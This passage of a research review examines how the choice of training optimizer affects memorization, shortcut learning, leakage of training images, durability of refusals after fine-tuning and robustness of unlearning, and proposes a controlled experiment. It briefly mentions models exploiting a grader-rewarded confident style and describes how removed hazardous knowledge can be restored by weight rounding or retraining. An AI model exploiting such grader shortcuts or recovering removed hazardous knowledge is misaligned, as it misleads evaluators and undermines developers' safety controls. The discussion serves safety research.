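| Muon | Σσᵢ/(N − 1) | about √d |

For large γ, the spread under gradient descent is close to √(Σσᵢ²), because the sum of squares is about γd³. Dividing gradient descent's margin-to-spread ratio by Muon's then gives the root mean square of the singular values divided by their mean. Because the singular values are unequal, their root mean square is larger than their mean, so gradient descent has the higher ratio. For a large random matrix, the quotient is 3π/8, or about 1.18.

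With less data, the 2 in γ + 2 matters. It comes from the overlaps that involve the question's own fact and the fact of each wrong answer, and it increases the spread under gradient descent but not under Muon. The theorem gives, for large γ,

ρ_GD / ρ_Muon ≈ (3π/8)(1 − 9/(10γ))

so gradient descent gains on Muon as the number of facts per dimension grows. In simulations with d = 512, the quotient rose from 0.53 at γ = ¼ to 1.16 at γ = 64 and passed 1 near γ = 5.

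The theorem doesn't explain why AdamW overtakes Muon, because it is about gradient descent. AdamW's first step is a sign step, and Li and colleagues simulated that too. The sign step's ratio also rose relative to Muon's with more data, but at γ = 64 it was still only 0.93 times Muon's.

Over 10,000 steps, with facts of unequal frequency, gradient descent again overtook Muon. The crossing point rose from γ = 4.0 at d = 64 to γ = 9.9 at d = 512, whereas in language models it falls as size increases. Measured in facts per weight (γ/d), it falls in the memory too, from about 0.06 to 0.02, so the analogy with language models holds only under this measure. The memory was also badly overloaded at some of the larger budgets. With d = 128 and γ = 16, gradient descent recalled only 20% of the facts and Muon 16%.

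### Why other studies favour Muon

Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict Ruan and colleagues' finding that language models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity after instruction fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of pretraining data, since they also find that Muon does better with little pretraining data.

The GPT-2 experiments of Liu and colleagues provide an independent check. Their models had 123 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens, or about 65 per parameter. For models of 100 million parameters, the crossover is 80 tokens per parameter on Alpaca and 40 on both mathematics datasets, so at 65 Muon should be ahead on instructions but behind on mathematics. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they used the same optimizer in both stages: Muon was clearly better on Alpaca, slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics.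 They attributed the weak result on mathematics to Muon's tendency to memorize. The data budget could also explain it, though the two studies used different text and training recipes.

The studies also measure different things. Ruan and colleagues reported perplexity on the new task but not how much the model forgot. Their image networks stayed frozen and so couldn't forget anything. Measuring only the new task favours Muon if the Muon model starts ahead, and in GPT-2 it started far ahead. Before fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' Muon model had a loss only 0.04 lower on web text, but 0.25 lower on Alpaca, 0.26 on code and 0.31 on mathematics.

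The studies still disagree about whether a model pretrained with Muon does better when it is also fine-tuned with Muon. Liu and colleagues and Qu and colleagues found that it does, while Li and colleagues found no consistent difference. Differences in how they fine-tuned may explain this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned for only about 305 steps, compared with 800 to 6,100 in the GPT-2 experiments, and a mismatch that grows with the strength of the updates might be hard to see in short runs. In addition, Qu and colleagues' comparison used Wikipedia text, which resembles the web text of pretraining. Li and colleagues don't necessarily expect their reversal on such data, because fine-tuning on it amounts to more pretraining.

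### Safety training is untested

These studies fine-tuned language models on mathematics, code, instruction following, music and a few standard language tasks. None trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and then checked whether the refusals survived further fine-tuning. They measured forgetting by the loss on general text or by accuracy on commonsense questions, which reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Safety training comes later and is much shorter, and a model might stop refusing while its loss on web text hardly changed. We therefore can't infer from AdamW's advantage at large data budgets whether safety training would last longer in a model pretrained with AdamW.

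## Is the optimizer a usable lever for safety?

People built Adam and Muon to train networks quickly, so the optimizers' influence on shortcuts, memorization and outliers is a side effect. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should also design optimizers to produce solutions with particular properties, and accept slower training where those properties are worth it. Their examples are sparsity, reduced forgetting and generalization to unfamiliar data. They don't discuss safety, but developers of safe models want similar properties.

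### Designing an update rule for its solution

The argument rests on the difference between the functions a network can represent and the functions training can reach. The architecture fixes the first set, and the optimizer, data and starting weights narrow it to the second. Pascanu and colleagues illustrate this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. With the right weights, such a network is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation. But to learn some of these computations, gradient descent would have to cross regions where the gradient almost vanishes and gives no direction. The networks that training can reach may therefore not be Turing complete, which is plausible but not proven.

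Their most concrete proposal concerns sparse weights. An existing method, Power-propagation, replaces each weight θ by φ|φ|^(α−1), with α above 1, and trains φ. The gradient for φ contains the factor |φ|^(α−1), so weights near zero hardly move. The same bias can go directly into the optimizer, entry by entry:

w ← w − η|w|^β g

For small steps, the chain rule makes the two methods equivalent when β = 2 − 2/α. When α = 2, β is 1, so a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient. Training then mostly adjusts weights that are already large, and one can delete most of the others afterwards with little harm. The drawbacks are slower training and the need to tune β and the learning rate carefully. Pascanu and colleagues didn't test the new rule, so the evidence that this produces sparse networks comes from the original method.

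Given this equivalence, Pascanu and colleagues ask why anyone would change the optimizer instead of the model. They answer that some biases are easier to express in the update rule, and that someone fine-tuning a pretrained model can't change its architecture but can still choose the optimizer. Another objection is that models should learn what they need from data, without biases built in by hand. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every training method has biases anyway, so researchers may as well understand and use them.

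### Shortcuts and memorized data

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass every test that contains the shortcut and then fail in use. Researchers have measured how the optimizer affects this reliance in image and text classifiers, and in the pixel experiment the better optimizer depended on the pixel's brightness. The safety case is an inference from these results to large language models, where the shortcut might be a confident style that graders reward whether or not the answer is right. The strength of such a shortcut would be hard to know in advance.

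Memorization has a more direct cost, because a published model can reveal its training data. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) reconstructed training images from the final weights of small classifiers. Their attack builds on the margin theorems. For gradient descent, the weights at the limiting solution are a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples with the smallest margin:

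θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The attacker knows θ and searches for inputs xᵢ that satisfy the equation. In a linear model, the gradient of the score is the input itself, so the weights are a mixture of training examples.

Muon and Adam satisfy looser conditions than gradient descent does. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, the gradient descent condition involves all million weights, up to a common scale. Muon's condition involves only the strongest singular directions, which take 1,998 numbers to describe if the largest singular value is unique. Adam's condition depends only on which weights in the network are largest and on their signs, which gives the attacker much less information about the data.

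The table shows results for networks that sort CIFAR-10 photos into vehicles and animals, all trained to a loss below 10⁻⁸. The score measures how closely the 30 best reconstructions resemble real training images. It is 1 for identical images, and Habani and colleagues treat anything above 0.4 as recognizable.

| Network and training set | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 100 images | 0.698 | 0.623 | 0.149 |
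| Two hidden layers, 500 images | 0.613 | 0.234 | 0.137 |
| Three hidden layers, 500 images | 0.423 | 0.417 | 0.123 |

Adam leaks the least in every row. Muon's lead over SGD is large in only one row and disappears with a different architecture. Habani and colleagues describe the optimizer as a practical privacy control but offer no formal guarantee. They tested each optimizer with an attack derived from its own margin condition, so Adam's low score may partly reflect a weak attack.

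The optimizers rank differently in language models. In Liu and colleagues' runs on shuffled text, SGD memorized less than AdamW, but its training loss was much higher. Muon ranks highest for memorization in both settings. Neither study supports a general claim that Adam protects privacy better than SGD.

### Keeping safety training, and keeping knowledge out

Developers want refusals to survive later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning reversal shows that the pretraining optimizer affects how much general knowledge a model forgets, but applying this result to refusals is an inference. A model that forgets less could also retain hazardous knowledge that developers want to remove.

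Removing such knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. The usual method minimizes one loss that rewards forgetting the chosen material, plus another that penalizes damage to everything else. The removal is often shallow, and rounding the weights or fine-tuning briefly can bring the material back. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning objectives fixed and varied the optimizer. They compared Sophia, which estimates curvature, with Adam, with versions of Adam that compress each step to 8 bits or to its sign, and with a zeroth-order method, which never computes a gradient. It nudges the weights θ by a small amount μ in a random direction u and uses the difference in the loss f:

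[(f(θ + μu) − f(θ − μu)) / 2μ] · u

On average, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the original loss f averaged over nearby weights. It therefore favours weights that still work after a small disturbance.

One test required models to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC News articles. Models trained with Sophia, Adam or compressed versions of Adam forgot about equally well at first. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits brought back more of the material with Sophia and Adam than with the compressed versions. When the models were retrained on the forgotten material for 100 steps, sign-based updates only occasionally helped prevent relearning, and the zeroth-order method prevented it best.

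That method also removed less of the targeted knowledge initially and did the most damage to knowledge the model should have kept, so some of its robustness might reflect a generally weaker model. That explanation is less likely because a hybrid that alternates Adam with zeroth-order steps preserved the other knowledge and still resisted both rounding and retraining. The hybrid also beat Adam at keeping hazardous biology knowledge out of a 7-billion-parameter model. Lang and colleagues explain the benefit of compressed steps as a kind of denoising, but this seems incomplete because rounding the steps doesn't round the weights. They didn't test Muon or Shampoo.

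This is the most direct of the safety results, because the experimenters changed the optimizer and measured a property that safety teams care about. The evidence on ease of inspection is less direct. Interventions on outliers show that the optimizer changes the coordinates of activations, but nobody has measured whether an auditor then finds a hidden behaviour faster.

### Data, architecture and other settings

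The choice of optimizer may be a detail compared with the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* by plotting the loss of over 6,000 checkpoints on one dataset against their loss on another. The resulting curve shifts if a change alters what models learn at a given loss, but not if it only speeds up learning. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve a lot, changing the architecture shifted it slightly, and changing the optimizer settings hardly shifted it.

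Two of the study's 417-million-parameter Llama models had the same average loss on general text, 3.58. Their losses on correct answers to MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, were 2.24 for the model trained on educational web pages and 5.33 for the one trained on ordinary web pages. Replacing Llama with Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, changed each MMLU loss by at most 0.29.

The test of the optimizer was much narrower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried Adam and AdamW but dropped Adam because its runs generally didn't converge, so their conclusion applies only to AdamW's settings. Results from Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 models suggest that a bigger change of optimizer can move the curve. Before fine-tuning, Muon's loss was only slightly lower than AdamW's on web text but about 0.3 lower on instructions, code and mathematics. That gap is about a tenth of the data's effect on MMLU, but MMLU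 was an extreme case. On the other four tasks listed for the same two Llama models, the data changed the loss by 0.07 to 0.52. An optimizer effect of 0.3 would not be negligible by comparison, although the tasks and models differ.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) found that networks with different architectures, optimizers and regularization pass through similar predictions during training, in the sense that a few dimensions describe nearly all of the variation. This seems to suggest that the optimizer matters even less, but the result only covers predictions on a fixed set of examples. Two networks can make the same predictions on every ordinary digit and still differ when the digit and the pixel conflict. Such a rare failure may matter more for safety than the average prediction.

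Ordinary training settings also affect which features a network learns. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features and made activations sparser across several datasets, architectures and optimizers. They trace the effect to confident mistakes on the few training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The usual classification loss penalizes such mistakes heavily. Changing the batch size can also restore sequential learning under Muon, and weight decay limits the size of the weights. If an experiment gives each optimizer its own learning rate and weight decay, differences that seem to come from the update rule may therefore come from these settings.

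Adjusting other settings, such as the learning rate, can't always replace changing the optimizer. Models trained with SOAP had far smaller outliers than those trained with AdamW at the same learning rate. A single setting can also improve one desirable property while worsening another. A lower learning rate reduced outliers in transformers, but Barsbey and colleagues needed a higher one to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

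For refusals, the evidence favours tuning before switching optimizers. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama models on harmless data and then sent them adversarial prompts. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, as judged by keyword matching. Keeping a running average of the weights also preserved safety. This averaging changes the update rule to influence the solution, so it fits the proposal of Pascanu and colleagues fairly well.

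Another advantage of post-training, the instruction and safety training that follows pretraining, is that developers can use examples to specify which requests a model should refuse. Switching to a new pretraining optimizer gives them no way to specify which behaviours they want.

### The cost of switching

SGD trains language models poorly, so its bias toward strong, simple features is mostly unavailable for them. The realistic options are AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and their relatives, and choosing among them for safety could mean slower training.

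That sacrifice may be smaller than the headline figures. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned ten optimizers at four model sizes. The advantage of matrix-based optimizers such as Muon over AdamW fell from 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At 1.1×, a 30-day run with Muon would take about 33 days with AdamW. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that, across seven optimizers, the tuned loss falls with the cube root of the amount of data. If so, and if the 1.1× is a saving in data, giving it up raises the reducible part of the loss by about 3%, which may still be decisive for a company in a race.

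The other drawbacks of switching optimizers are small. The switch takes little new code, requires no new data and doesn't change the compute needed to run the finished model, whereas a new architecture usually needs new software for serving the model. AdamW stores one more running average than Muon, which takes about 4 terabytes of extra memory for a trillion parameters at four bytes each. But changing the pretraining optimizer requires training from scratch, as changing the architecture or dataset does. After pretraining, the optimizer is easy to change, though Qu and colleagues found that a mismatch with the pretraining optimizer can disrupt what the model has already learned.

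Filtering the training data is more precise than changing the optimizer. A developer can filter out documents about pathogens and keep those about vaccines, but an optimizer that slows the learning of rare facts would slow learning about both.

### A fair test

Observations of released models can't settle the question. Some users say informally that Moonshot's Kimi models, trained largely with Muon, answer differently from Llama or Claude models, and suggest that the optimizer is part of the reason. But Moonshot's staff say they put great effort into curating their data, and the models also differ in architecture and post-training, so their answers could differ even if the optimizer had no effect.

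A controlled test could pretrain one architecture on one dataset with AdamW, Muon and SOAP. Every optimizer needs a comparable tuning budget, and the AdamW baseline must be strong. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune for AdamW, including the warmup, the decay schedule, both averaging constants, gradient clipping and numerical precision. With five random seeds per optimizer, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between optimizers that is twice the standard deviation across seeds. With three seeds, the difference has to be about three standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

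The better way to match the loss is to give the faster optimizer a shorter run with a complete learning-rate schedule. Stopping a longer run early leaves the learning rate high, so the network isn't comparable to a finished one. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) offers a way to predict how long the shorter run should be. It fits the exponents that relate loss to model size and data on a reference optimizer, usually AdamW, and then estimates only a few scaling factors for each of the others. Since the shorter run sees less text, the test also needs a comparison between runs of equal length. If a property differs in the same direction in both comparisons, the difference is unlikely to come from the loss or the amount of data alone.

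Each pretrained model should then go through the same safety training and later fine-tuning, once with AdamW and once with Muon. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues used both optimizers only on the Muon-pretrained models. If refusals last longer in AdamW-pretrained models under both fine-tuning optimizers, the difference comes from pretraining, but if they last longer only when the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers match, it comes from the mismatch.

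The behavioural tests need material that the experimenters planted themselves:

- a shortcut whose strength they can vary, as Dragutinović and colleagues did with the pixel
- rare facts and shuffled text, to separate useful recall from memorized noise
- harmful requests before and after harmless fine-tuning, with human checks on what counts as a refusal
- hazardous knowledge that the experimenters remove and then try to restore.

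Internal measurements on the same networks would include kurtosis, the number of neurons needed per token, and how quickly auditors find a planted behaviour. Without the behavioural results, nobody could tell whether a change in rank or sparsity made the model safer.

The design also needs AdamW runs with other learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays, plus runs with one change to the data and one to the architecture. The optimizer is a separate lever only if Muon or SOAP reaches a combination of loss and safety that no AdamW setting reaches. The data and architecture runs show how large the optimizer's effect is relative to the effects of those changes.

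The basic version requires a modest amount of compute. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 60 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 150 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% efficiency, so fifteen runs need about 2,250 chip-hours, not counting tuning and the additional arms. Li and colleagues have already completed far more than fifteen pretraining runs with models up to this size. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether any safety effect shrinks as models grow, as the speed advantage did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.
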